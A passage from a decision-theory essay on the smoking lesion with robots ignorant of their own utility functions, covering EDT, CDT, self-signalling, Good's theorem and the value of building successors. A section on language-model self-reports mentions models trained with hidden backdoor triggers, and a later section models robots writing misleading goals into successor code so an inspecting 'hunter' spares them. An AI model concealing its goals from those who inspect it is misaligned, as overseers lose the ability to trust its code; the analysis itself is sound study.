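An EDT smoke-lover's calculation has the same form. If u is 10 for smoking, v is −100 for being a smoke-lover and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1, then smoking scores 10 − 100s₁ and not smoking scores −100s₀, as before.

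What the person infers from her action depends on whether she allows for her own wish to look good. Suppose first that robots take their actions at face value, as if nobody ever chose an action for what it revealed. Each robot then infers that it is a smoke-lover if and only if it smokes. A smoke-lover compares −90 for smoking with 0 for not smoking, so it doesn't smoke and wrongly concludes that it is safe.

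Now suppose that the robots do allow for the motive. They know that smoke-lovers abstain too, so abstaining leaves s at one half and scores −50. If a robot would still take smoking as proof that it was a smoke-lover, smoking scores −90, and every smoke-lover goes on abstaining. This is an equilibrium in which smoke-lovers give up a pleasure without even getting any reassurance in return. They only avoid worse news. (Exploration upsets this pattern, because some smokers are then non-smoke-lovers, and it produces the balance that Demski described.)

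In Bodner and Prelec's model, however, a person values a good opinion of herself for its own sake, and her action produces it. A causalist can therefore signal to herself without making a mistake, so evidence that people self-signal does not by itself show that they follow EDT. The smoke-lover, by contrast, cares about the hunter rather than its opinion of itself, and abstaining has no effect on the hunter.

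Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole give self-signalling a practical purpose in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). They model a person who is unsure how well she can resist temptation. She feels the strength of a temptation when she faces it, but she can't reliably recall the feeling later, so she judges her willpower by what she did. If she gives in today, she may conclude that she is weak and see little point in trying tomorrow. So she has a reason to resist today, even if a single lapse would do no harm in itself.

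In equilibrium, some people with weaker wills resist temptation too, so a good record is only partial evidence of willpower. Judging themselves by their record can help people keep to their plans, but someone may also refuse a harmless indulgence for fear of what she would later conclude about herself. Bénabou and Tirole suggest this as an explanation for miserly and compulsive behaviour. In *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), they apply the same idea to moral values, which a person occasionally glimpses and otherwise infers from her past conduct.

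Here, too, CDT can recommend the signal, because the person's choice today affects what she will believe tomorrow, and those beliefs will affect what she does. She knows at least something about her motives when she acts and forgets it afterwards, whereas the robot lacks the information when it chooses.

### Choosing not to find out

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, tested these ideas by giving people a chance to be selfish without having to see it clearly. Some participants chose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and giving the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the equal split. A second group knew what they would get but not whether the $6 option would leave the stranger with $1 or $5. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but over 40 per cent did not. Among those in the second group whose $6 option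 did leave the stranger with $1, only 38 per cent chose the equal split.

The samples were small, but many other researchers have since run versions of the experiment. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined results from more than 6,000 participants. They found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. People also behaved altruistically about 16 percentage points less often when they could avoid this information than when they received it automatically.

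Self-signalling explains this. Someone who clicks the button and then takes the $6 learns something unwelcome about how much she cares about other people. If she doesn't click, she can take the $6 and still think she might have shared. Like the smoke-lover that gives up a cigarette, she avoids learning her type, but she gains money by doing so, while the smoke-lover loses 10.

If people already knew exactly how generous they were, they could learn nothing about their generosity from their choices, and they would have no such reason to avoid the button. The results suggest that people are at least partly ignorant of their own values. But some participants may not have bothered to click, and others may have worried about what the experimenters would think. The participants are also less ignorant of their values than the robots are, since a person who avoids evidence of her selfishness probably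 suspects what she would find.

### Can language models describe what they have learned to prefer?

A large language model acquires its dispositions in training, which adjusts billions of numbers. Nobody writes down a utility function that it could look up, and its dispositions may not be orderly enough to fit one. It can still describe itself, and researchers can compare these descriptions with its behaviour.

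In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao, Martín Soto and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of economic choices in which the answer was always the riskier option. The examples never described the choices as risky or mentioned the model's attitude to risk. When asked to describe that attitude in one word, the model gave answers such as "bold". A version trained on safe choices gave answers such as "cautious". Models trained to write insecure code also rated their own code as less secure.

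The self-descriptions had limits. The researchers trained some models to behave differently when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. These models could often indicate in a multiple-choice question that their behavior depended on a trigger, but they usually could not name it when asked directly.

Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris, Keerthi Reddy and Jorge Morales (2025) measured the accuracy of such reports in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller model to make choices based on randomly generated preferences, such as how much natural light matters relative to quiet when choosing a flat. They then asked the models how much weight they gave to each attribute. The reported and actual weights correlated at roughly 0.5. Further training in describing their own choices accurately raised the correlation to roughly 0.75, and the improvement carried over to preferences that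 this training had not covered.

This is close to asking whether a robot's world-model contains its utility function, and it seems to contain an imprecise copy. A rough calculation shows how imprecise. If the actual and reported weights both followed a bell curve around zero, a correlation of 0.5 would mean the report had the right sign two thirds of the time, and 0.75 would mean about 77 per cent. An EDT smoke-lover needs reports that are right at least nine times out of ten before it starts to smoke, which would require a correlation of about 0.95.

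It is less clear where the reports come from. A model might in some sense inspect its own preferences, or it might infer them as an outsider would. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) tested for the difference in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 openly available models about grammar and likely next words, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models actually gave to sentences and words. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. The researchers found no evidence of this.

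That result concerns knowledge of language, and a model might have better access to its preferences. The tickle defence depends on the robot having an accurate belief about its type when it chooses, regardless of where the belief came from. A robot that correctly inferred its type from a factory brochure would be as well placed as one that felt a craving. The studies of preferences test accuracy by asking the model questions, but a model that can answer them may not use that information when it makes a decision.

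In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested more directly whether a model can detect its own internal states. He inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it rarely claimed to notice anything when he had inserted nothing.

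A detector like that fails in a different way from one that often gives the wrong answer. Suppose it identified one smoke-lover in five and never raised a false alarm. The smoke-lovers it identified would be certain of their type and would smoke under EDT. The rest would make up four ninths of the robots that received no signal, so they would still refuse to smoke to avoid evidence that they are smoke-lovers.

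## Whether building a successor reveals the builder's values

A robot that cannot discover its own type might still build a successor that can. But an EDT robot treats its actions as evidence, including the act of building. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, explain that when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, its actions both influence that world and are evidence about it. In their example, looking at cat pictures is a way to put off work and perhaps also a sign of bad air in the room. Similarly, building a successor is a way to get better decisions about smoking, and it may also be a sign that the builder loves to smoke.

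### Choosing a policy in advance

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski looked for a problem that an EDT agent would get wrong even if she chose a policy at the start of her life and kept to it. Choosing a policy in advance removes many of EDT's supposed failures. In XOR blackmail, for example, an EDT agent pays once she has received the letter about termites. Suppose that the chance of termites is 1 per cent, the damage they do is $1,000,000, and the demand is for $1,000. Before any letter arrives, she can see that her policy doesn't affect whether she has termites. If her policy is to refuse, she expects to lose $10,000 to termites. If it is to pay, she expects to lose a further $990 in payments, because she will receive a letter whenever the house is sound. She therefore decides to refuse.

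This works because the agent chooses as she would have before the misleading evidence reached her. The robots have never received any evidence about their type, so they have no such earlier point to choose from. A robot with nothing to observe has only two policies, to smoke or not to smoke, and adopting the policy of smoking is as strong a sign of being a smoke-lover as smoking is. Demski concluded that choosing in advance changes nothing for the robots.

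Suppose an engineer at the factory had to pick one program for all the robots before assigning their types. She would get the highest possible average utility from a program that looks up the robot's utility function and acts on it. Smoke-lovers would then get −90 and non-smoke-lovers 0, an average of −45. But a robot cannot choose from the engineer's position, because by the time it chooses anything, it already has one of the two utility functions and uses it to rank its options.

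### The exchange about utility access

The commenter who suggested utility access thought it would overturn Demski's conclusion, because both types could turn themselves into CDT agents that consult their true utility functions, and this would be an equilibrium. The commenter admitted there were also bad equilibria, in which non-smoke-lovers keep EDT and smoke-lovers switch only some of the time. The commenter blamed these on a peculiarity of the example, in which smoke-lovers have a reason to abandon EDT while non-smoke-lovers have "exactly zero" reason.

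The reply was that non-smoke-lovers have a reason not to switch. They do not know their true utility function, so they think a successor with access to it might smoke. If they wanted a CDT successor, they would rather give it non-smoke-loving goals. But doing so would be evidence of their type, which would probably cancel any reason for switching. The commenter agreed and called the setting confusing.

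Neither side gave figures, but we can work them out from the payoffs. Assume that building is free, and that a successor with utility access smokes if and only if its builder is a smoke-lover. At even odds, a smoke-lover's decision calculation gives building a score of

0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45,

and a non-smoke-lover's gives it

0.5 × (−101) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.5.

A robot that doesn't build a successor keeps making its own decisions. Under EDT it almost always abstains, which scores −50 for both types. A smoke-lover therefore gains 5 by building a successor, while a non-smoke-lover loses 0.5.

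The non-smoke-lover would never incur this loss, because its successor would look up its utility function, find that it dislikes paying for cigarettes, and abstain. The robot is like a man who has forgotten that he dislikes olives and won't let the waiter check what he usually orders in case he turns out to like them, even though he would get olives only if he liked them. The robot makes this mistake because of the mismatch Treutlein identified. The −101 is the value a non-smoke-lover assigns to a cigarette that only a smoke-lover's successor would smoke.

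If cigarettes were free, the non-smoke-lover would score building at exactly −50 and would be indifferent, as the commenter had supposed.

### Why the robots do not all build

Half a unit is enough to undo the commenter's equilibrium. Let s₁ now stand for the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it builds a successor with utility access, and s₀ for the probability given that it does not. The scores are

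smoke-lover builds: −90s₁  
non-smoke-lover builds: −101s₁  
either type does not build: −100s₀.

Suppose every robot builds unless exploration makes it do otherwise, and both types explore equally often. Then s₁ and s₀ are both one half. Smoke-lovers are content to build, but non-smoke-lovers would rather not, so this is not an equilibrium.

It then breaks down quickly. Suppose one in ten non-smoke-lovers has stopped building, while only one in a hundred smoke-lovers doesn't build, because of exploration. Non-builders are now mostly non-smoke-lovers, with s₀ at about 0.09. Not building scores about −9 for either type, while building scores about −47 for a smoke-lover and −53 for a non-smoke-lover. The first non-smoke-lovers to stop gained only half a unit, but a smoke-lover would now gain about 38 units by stopping.

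The robots settle where almost none of either type build, so s₀ is about one half. A smoke-lover is then indifferent between building and not building when 90s₁ = 50, which makes s₁ about 0.556. A non-smoke-lover scores building at about −56 and builds only by exploration. If smoke-lovers build at k times the exploration rate, s₁ = k / (k + 1), so k is 1.25. With an exploration rate of 1 per cent, about 125 of every 10,000 smoke-lovers and 100 of every 10,000 non-smoke-lovers would build. This is the commenter's bad equilibrium, and it is the only equilibrium with these payoffs.

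Smoke-lovers build successors even less often than they would smoke themselves, and they would smoke at only 1.5 times the exploration rate. A smoke-lover values a cigarette it smokes itself at the full 10 units, but a successor's cigarette counts only if the successor finds that its builder loves smoking. At even odds, this halves the cigarette's expected value to 5 units, so less bad news is enough to outweigh it.

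The difference is larger when smoke-lovers are rare. If they make up a share n of the robots, with n below 0.9, a smoke-lover is indifferent when s₁ = n / 0.9. Bayes' theorem then gives

k = (1 − n) / (0.9 − n).

When n is 0.1, smoke-lovers build at 1.125 times the exploration rate, although they would smoke at 2.25 times that rate.

The commenter's equilibrium narrowly fails, and a slight asymmetry in exploration could make it hold. Non-smoke-lovers are willing to build if s₀ is above 0.505. When everyone else builds, s₀ is that high only if smoke-lovers fail to build at least about 2 per cent more often than non-smoke-lovers do, for example at a rate of 1.03 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Not building would then be slightly bad news, and every robot would build to avoid it. The smoke-lovers would get their cigarettes because of an accident in how robots explore, so this outcome does little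 to support EDT.

In Treutlein's reversed case, where a smoke-lover gains from smoking only if the hunter destroys it, utility access works much better. A smoke-lover scores building at 10s₁ and abstaining at 0, so it builds whatever s₁ is. A non-smoke-lover scores building at −100s₁ and does not build. As more smoke-lovers build, s₁ rises, which makes building look even better to them. An EDT population that learned only by counting smokers could get stuck never smoking, but one with utility access would not. A CDT smoke-lover also builds, because 10 × 0.5 is more than 0, and so gets the 10 units it would have missed by deciding for itself.

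### Writing the goals out

A robot in the main example could instead write a successor's goals, giving it the payoffs of either a smoke-lover ("loves smoking") or a non-smoke-lover ("does not smoke"). If s is the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given the option it has taken, the options score as follows.

| Option | Smoke-lover's score | At even odds | Non-smoke-lover's score | At even odds |
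|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "loves smoking" | 10 − 100s | −40 | −1 − 100s | −51 |
| Gives utility access | −90s | −45 | −101s | −50.5 |
| Writes "does not smoke" | −100s | −50 | −100s | −50 |
| Builds nothing and abstains | −100s | −50 | −100s | −50 |

The top row repeats the original problem. A successor that loves smoking will smoke, so the builder gets the same scores as for smoking. EDT smoke-lovers again settle at 1.5 times the exploration rate.

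A non-smoke-lover that writes "does not smoke" gets the behaviour it wants, but it also gets good news only if smoke-lovers are less likely to write that goal. Suppose non-smoke-lovers write it five times as often as smoke-lovers do. The probability that a writer is a smoke-lover is then one sixth, so writing scores −16.7, compared with about −50 for building nothing. But a smoke-lover's score for this option is also −100s, so it sees the same improvement of 33 units and writes the goal too. More smoke-lovers do this until they are as common among the writers as among the other robots, and writing scores −50 again. Writing the goal then brings no good news, and the smoke-lovers who write it still get no cigarettes.

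Economists would call this a failed signal. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes how a qualification can help employers identify able workers even if it teaches the workers nothing. This works only if other workers find the qualification so much harder to obtain that the higher wage isn't worth the effort. A smoke-lover that copies "does not smoke" gives up 10 units for news that can be worth up to 100, so the sacrifice is too small to distinguish the types. If destruction were worth only −5, smoke-lovers would smoke and expect 10 − 5 = 5 rather than abstain and expect 0, and the robots could easily infer their types.

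The reply to the commenter also raised a compromise, in which the successor switches between consulting the true utility function and following a written one, but suggested that this would probably not help because any useful switching rule would reveal too much. A simple example supports this, in which the successor consults the true function with probability x and otherwise follows "does not smoke". At even odds, a smoke-lover scores this successor at −50 + 5x and a non-smoke-lover at −50 − 0.5x, so smoke-lovers want x to be 1 and non-smoke-lovers want it to be 0. Reducing x makes the successor less revealing only by making it less useful to smoke-lovers. With x at one tenth, a smoke-lover gains only half a unit, and is indifferent once smoke-lovers build such successors at 1.02 times the exploration rate.

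### Builders that follow other rules

A CDT robot keeps s at one half, so it uses the columns for even odds. A smoke-lover writes "loves smoking" into its successor, which scores −40. A non-smoke-lover writes "does not smoke" or builds no successor, and either choice scores −50. Each type prefers a successor with the right written goals to one with utility access, although its world-model does not specify which goals are right. The robot ranks the candidates by its hidden utility function, and the highest-ranked candidate is the one whose written goals match that function. The reply to the commenter briefly notes that the handwritten function and the one the successor would look up would be the same.

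The code a CDT builder writes therefore fully reveals the builder's type. The builder can read the code to learn whether the hunter is coming, but the prospect of learning this doesn't affect what it writes.

A ratifying robot does the same, because choosing between the two sets of written goals gives it the same scores as choosing whether to smoke. It has no reason to switch to utility access, because once it has written the goals that match its type, a successor that looked them up would score no better.

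Averaging robots do what the commenter hoped EDT robots would do. They score a successor's smoking at −90 if they are smoke-lovers and its abstaining at 0 if they are not, so utility access averages −45 for both types. A successor that always smokes scores −45.5, and one that never smokes scores −50. Every averaging robot therefore orders utility access, and the order reveals nothing about the robot that placed it. A builder learns its type only when it sees whether its successor smokes.

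### Binding a later self

After conceding the point about non-smoke-lovers, the commenter added that an agent that does not commit to a policy once and for all "doesn't trust its future-self". This distrust is visible in a variant of the example where an engineer will tell every EDT robot its type tomorrow, before it decides whether to smoke. If the robots do nothing today, smoke-lovers will smoke tomorrow and non-smoke-lovers will not. But each robot can bind itself today to abstain whatever the engineer says.

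Staying free leads to the same behaviour as building a successor with utility access, so the two options have the same scores. Binding itself scores the same for the agent as not building. A non-smoke-lover prefers to bind itself, by half a unit, because it fears that it might turn out to love smoking and then smoke. Binding therefore becomes a sign of being a non-smoke-lover, so smoke-lovers bind themselves too. When a smoke-lover learns its type the next day, it would rather smoke, at −90, than abstain, at −100, but its commitment prevents it from smoking.

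Everitt and colleagues define time inconsistency as planning a later action and then changing one's mind, even though events went as planned. They attribute it to bad planning by an agent that wrongly anticipates its own actions. The robot, by contrast, correctly anticipates what it will do if it loves smoking, and tries to prevent that.

They also find that EDT extends to a series of choices in two natural ways, whereas CDT extends in only one. An EDT agent can update its beliefs on its next action alone or on its whole policy. For the robots, this difference can determine whether smoke-lovers smoke. Suppose that a robot cannot bind itself and that every robot will listen to the engineer. If it updates only on its next action, which is to listen, it learns nothing about its type today. Tomorrow it will know its type, so it will learn nothing more from smoking, and a smoke-lover will smoke.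 If it updates on its whole policy, "listen, and smoke if I love smoking" is itself evidence of its type, and a smoke-lover prefers a policy of abstaining whatever it hears. Such a robot has to keep to its policy after learning its type, even though it would then do better by breaking it.

Commitment matters for successors in the same way. A builder that can scrap its successor before the successor acts faces the building decision again at each opportunity. A non-smoke-lover would rather scrap a new successor, so keeping one would become a sign of loving smoking, and smoke-lovers would scrap theirs too. The builder's distrust ends only if the successor reports what it has found before the builder can interfere. The builder then knows its own type, and neither type gains anything by stopping the successor. But an EDT builder that foresees the report still has the original reasons not to build.

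### A hunter who reads the code

In all these cases, the hunter already knows every robot's type, and only the builder learns from the successor. Suppose instead that the hunter has no list and must judge the robots by the successors they build. Everitt and colleagues point out that other agents may be able to predict an AI system better than they can a person, because they may have its source code. The hunter reads each successor's code as soon as a robot builds it. He does not watch what the successors do afterward, and returns later to destroy the robots he has marked.

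Suppose first that he marks a robot only if the goals written in its successor's code favour smoking. At even odds, the options score as follows.

| Option | Smoke-lover's score | Non-smoke-lover's score |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "loves smoking" | −90 | −101 |
| Gives utility access | +5 | −0.5 |
| Writes "does not smoke" | 0 | 0 |

Writing "does not smoke" now protects a smoke-lover, whereas before it could at most have reassured the robot. The code influences the hunter, so CDT counts his response as an effect of what the robot writes. EDT and CDT therefore agree that a smoke-lover should conceal its love of smoking. When the hunter had a list, the same concealment looked like a mistake because it did not deceive the hunter.

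A smoke-lover does even better with utility access. The successor's code contains an instruction to look up its builder's utility function, and this instruction is the same whichever type of robot ordered it, so the hunter spares the successor. The successor then learns that its builder loves smoking, and the smoke-lover gets +10.

A more careful hunter would ask which robots order such code. Smoke-lovers prefer utility access and non-smoke-lovers prefer to write "does not smoke", so he would suspect a robot that leaves its goals unwritten of being a smoke-lover. Suppose he destroys any robot he thinks is more than 60 per cent likely to be one. If mainly smoke-lovers order utility access, he destroys every robot that orders it. A smoke-lover then values utility access at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−100) = −95 and writes "does not smoke" instead. Half of the robots that write this are smoke-lovers,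 which is below the hunter's threshold, so he destroys none of them. Each smoke-lover gives up a cigarette worth 10 to avoid destruction worth −100.

If the robots explore, smoke-lovers can still order utility access a little more often than non-smoke-lovers. They reach the hunter's limit of 60 per cent when they order it at 1.5 times the exploration rate. He needs to destroy only one in twenty of the robots that order it to keep smoke-lovers at that rate. A CDT smoke-lover then scores 5 − 0.05 × 100 = 0 for ordering it, no better than for writing "does not smoke".

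The hunter could also watch what the successors do instead of who orders utility access. Suppose he destroyed every robot whose successor smoked. A successor that had utility access and knew this would compare −90 for smoking with 0 for abstaining, so it would abstain whichever type had built it, and the hunter would learn nothing. Utility access reveals the builder's type only if the successor acts differently for the two types, as it would if it did not know the hunter was watching.

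A smoke-lover therefore ends up with very different amounts depending on what the hunter knows.

| What the hunter goes by | Writes "loves smoking" | Gives utility access | Writes "does not smoke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| His list | −90 | −90 | −100 |
| The code at face value | −90 | +10 | 0 |
| The code and which robots tend to order it | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| The code and whether the successor smokes, if the successor knows this | −90 | 0 | 0 |

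### Delegates whose instructions others can see

Economists have studied similar choices by people and firms. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by sending an agent with firm instructions and no authority to concede. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied the idea to firms in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). An owner who cares only about profit may publicly reward her manager for sales as well as profit. Her rivals then expect the manager to produce more, so they produce less.

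For example, suppose two firms sell the same product, and each earns 30 minus their combined output on every unit it sells, after production costs. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 10 and earns 100. If one owner instead rewards her manager for sales in the way that maximises her firm's profit, her firm produces 15 and earns 112.5, while the other produces 7.5 and earns 56.25. If both owners do this, each firm produces 12 and earns only 72.

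Rivals respond in this way only if they can see the manager's instructions and trust that the owner won't change them secretly. In *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), Michael Katz found that instructions rivals cannot see are often useless as commitments. The robots' hunter needs the same assurance, because otherwise a smoke-lover could show him the code "does not smoke" and then install a different successor.

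In these models, however, everyone knows what the owner wants. Rivals use the manager's goals to predict what he will do, but learn nothing from them about the owner's values. She may deliberately choose a manager whose goals differ from her own. Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a society can benefit from appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the society does, because people will then expect less inflation. Anyone who inferred public opinion from that banker's views would overestimate how much the public dislikes inflation.

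Roger Myerson's *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (1983) studies a case closer to that of the robots, in which someone with private information must choose the rules under which she and other people will act. Her choice might reveal what she knows, but Myerson argues that it never needs to. If she would choose different rules depending on what she knows, she can always propose a single procedure instead, in which she confidentially reports her information and the corresponding rules are then applied. Since she would propose the same procedure whatever she knew, the proposal reveals nothing.

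A successor with utility access is a procedure of this kind. If both types of robot ordered it, the hunter could not tell them apart by reading the code. But Myerson's chooser knows her own private information, while the robots do not know their types. A non-smoke-lover that knew its type would score 0 whether it gave its successor utility access or wrote "does not smoke", so it could order utility access like the other robots. Because it does not know its type, it scores utility access at −0.5 and writes out its goals instead, which gives the hunter a reason to suspect robots that did not write out theirs.

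## What access to the true utility function is worth

Most of a robot's score for a successor with utility access reflects the chance that the hunter will come, so the score has to be compared with those of the robot's other options. Let the value of access be the score of a successor with utility access minus the score of the best option without such a successor. If positive, this value is the most the robot would give up to get access, and if it is negative, the robot would accept access only if given something in return.

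### The price under each rule

At even odds, a CDT smoke-lover scores utility access at −45 and smoking for itself at −40, so access is worth −5 to it. A CDT non-smoke-lover scores access at −50.5 and abstaining at −50, so access is worth −0.5 to it. Both types would therefore refuse access to their own values even if they gave up nothing to get it.

Under EDT, the value of access depends on what the robots infer from building. At the building equilibrium, a smoke-lover is indifferent between access and abstaining, so access is worth 0 to it. A non-smoke-lover scores access at −56.1 and abstaining at −50, so access is worth −6.1 to it.

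Access ends up worth 0 to smoke-lovers because they build until the bad news cancels the benefit. Some would still build if access carried a fee. A fee of 2 would lower their building rate from 1.25 to 1.14 times the exploration rate, and only a fee of 5 or more would stop them from choosing to build at all.

A ratifying robot knows its type once it knows its choice, so access would not improve its score, and both prices are 0.

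An averaging robot of either type scores access at −45 and its best alternative, smoking, at −45.5, so its price is +0.5. If smoke-lovers make up a share n of the robots, access scores −90n, smoking −1 − 89n and abstaining −100n. The price is therefore

−90n − max(−1 − 89n, −100n) = min(1 − n, 10n).

When smoke-lovers are common, robots without access all smoke, so access saves the non-smoke-lovers the price of a cigarette. When smoke-lovers are rare, access instead lets them enjoy smoking, because all the robots would otherwise abstain. The value of access peaks at 10/11, or about 0.91, when the share of smoke-lovers, n, is 1/11. At that share, an averaging robot without access is indifferent between smoking and abstaining.

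We can compare these prices with what each robot would actually gain, given its real type and what it would do without access.

| Rule | Smoke-lover's price | Its actual gain | Non-smoke-lover's price | Its actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | −5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| EDT (at equilibrium) | 0 | +10 | −6.1 | 0 |
| Ratifiability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaging | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |

The EDT row ignores exploration. Three of the eight prices are negative, even though no robot would lose anything by accepting access. The averaging robots' price equals the average of what the two types would gain. The EDT smoke-lover would gain the most from access but would give up nothing at the margin to get it.

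### Why access looks like a gamble

A CDT robot of either type has a successor with utility access that, according to its world-model, is equally likely to smoke or not. A smoke-lover therefore expects a 50% chance of losing a cigarette worth 10, which accounts for the −5. A non-smoke-lover expects a 50% chance that its successor will buy an unwanted cigarette, which accounts for the −0.5.

The robots would give these same scores to a successor that decided by tossing a coin. For a smoke-lover, the coin scores 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × (−50) = −45, and for a non-smoke-lover it scores 0.5 × (−51) + 0.5 × (−50) = −50.5. The successor with access always does what its builder wants, while the coin-tosser does so only half the time. The scores miss this difference because it depends on how well the successor's choice matches the builder's utility function, which the builder's world-model doesn't identify.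 An averaging robot scores the coin at −47.75, below access at −45, because it evaluates each possible finding with the utilities that go with it.

Self-ignorance doesn't always make access look bad. In Treutlein's reversed case, a successor with utility access smokes only if the hunter is coming, which is when smoking benefits a smoke-lover. A CDT smoke-lover therefore values access at +5, as an averaging robot does. A CDT non-smoke-lover values access at −50 because it imagines the successor smoking on its behalf and making it ill, though its successor would never do so.

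### Good's theorem

The averaging robot never assigns a negative value to access to the true utility function, whatever the payoffs. This follows from a theorem usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

Suppose that an agent can choose an action now, or learn the answer to a question and then choose. Write e for an answer. The theorem says that

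Σ P(e) · maxₐ E[U | e, a] ≥ maxₐ E[U | a],

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The left side is the expected utility of learning first, and the right side is that of choosing now.

To prove it, let b be the best action to choose now. Whatever the answer is, the best action given that answer scores at least as well as b does:

maxₐ E[U | e, a] ≥ E[U | e, b].

Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over the answers gives the value of learning first on the left and E[U | b], the value of choosing now, on the right. The two are equal if b is still a best action after every possible answer. Otherwise, learning first is strictly better.

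In *Don't look now*, Ahmed and Salow (2017) compare this with taxation. Suppose a government wants the highest total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that maximizes that state's income. The second option cannot produce a lower total, because no state earns less than it would under the single regime.

When the question is which utility function the agent has, the theorem becomes

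E[max U] ≥ max E[U].

On the left, the agent finds the best action under each utility function and then averages the results. On the right, it averages first and chooses one action for all of them. For the smoking robots, the two sides are −45 and −45.5.

The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work:

1. The agent maximises expected utility, and she evaluates learning with the same utility function that will guide her later choice.
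2. She is certain that she will update her beliefs by conditionalisation, which means adopting the probabilities she now has given the answer, and that she will then choose the best action.
3. The information is free. It takes no time or money, and getting it changes neither her options nor what she wants.
4. Neither her decision to learn nor her later action is evidence about the facts that determine her payoffs.
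5. Exactly one answer is true, and she learns which one.

Good's theorem applies even if the agent learns nothing for certain about the payoffs. For example, it covers a tip on a horse race from someone who may be wrong, provided that she knows what he said and has some opinion about his reliability. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to an agent who isn't even sure what she has observed and shifts her probabilities without becoming certain of any answer.

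The self-ignorant robots violate the first assumption. A CDT smoke-lover scores its successor by a smoke-lover's utilities, but according to its world-model, the successor may choose by a non-smoke-lover's. If the robot were certain that every successor would choose by a smoke-lover's utilities, it would expect −90 when the successor found that the hunter was coming and +10 when it found that he was not. The average is −40, the same as smoking without finding out, so the information would be worth 0. Its value of −5 comes entirely from the robot's expectation that the successor may choose by different utilities.

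### Evidence that misleads

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". The proof can still be valid, since any of its assumptions may fail.

Ahmed and Salow argue against the fifth one with an example of inexact observation. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who looks at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even and one is odd, so looking gives her two-to-one evidence that the number is even, when it is actually odd. At every position, looking favors the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even.

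Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or the same amount for a bet that returns $1 if it is even. Before looking, she expects to lose 10 cents on either bet, so she buys neither. After looking, she gives the wrong answer a probability of two thirds, so she bets on it, expecting to gain about 7 cents, and always loses her 60 cents. She knows all this in advance, so she should refuse to look even though looking is free.

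She could correct for the problem if she knew exactly what her evidence was. The evidence "52, 53 or 54" arises only when the hand is at 53, so she could infer the exact position. But Ahmed and Salow argue that inexact vision may not tell her exactly what her evidence is, and philosophers disagree about whether evidence can work like this. The example therefore supports the claim that the theorem isn't a platitude better than it supports the claim that anyone should avoid looking at clocks.

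Ahmed and Salow replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is worthwhile only if it is a way of doing that. A successor with access to the builder's true utility function does it without the builder having to look. Whether the successor smokes depends on whether the builder loves smoking, even if the builder never finds out.

### Paying not to look

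EDT creates a different problem, because an agent's decision to learn, or what she will do once she has learned, can be evidence about her payoffs. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem, called Optional Newcomb, that shows how much an EDT agent may give up to stay ignorant. The experimenters will show the agent what is in the closed box unless she pays them $1. She then chooses between that box alone and both boxes. As before, the closed box contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected her to take it alone.

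If she sees the contents, her choice tells her nothing more about them. She will take both boxes, because both contain $1,000 more than one. She knows this in advance, and so does the predictor. If she doesn't look, she will follow EDT in the usual way and take only the closed box. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time about her final choice, her options at the start score

paying not to look: 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 1 = 989,999  
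looking: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

She therefore pays the dollar, and would pay up to $979,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so she does not pay to look.

The evidentialist can point out that agents who pay usually leave with nearly a million dollars, while agents who look usually leave with a thousand. Isaacs and Levinstein themselves find the case less damaging than it first appears. The agent wants to stop her later self from making a choice she now regards as bad, not to shield herself from bad news for its own sake. She would rather look for free and commit to the closed box whatever she sees, but she can't bind herself that way.

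The essay *Can you control the past?* suggests that attractive versions of EDT may require the agent to follow the policy she would have wanted to commit to before she had certain information. Such an agent's policy is to take only the closed box, so she scores 990,000 whether or not she looks, and she has no reason to pay. The drawback is that one time in a hundred she will see an empty box, know that $1,000 is available beside it, and leave with nothing.

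Isaacs and Levinstein think another case, Torture, is worse for EDT. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether John will go free or be tortured. In each of two rounds, a light flashes, green with 90 per cent probability if he will go free and red with 90 per cent probability if he will be tortured. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, regardless of the coin. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is sure that he always makes the same decision on seeing red, and he now sees red.

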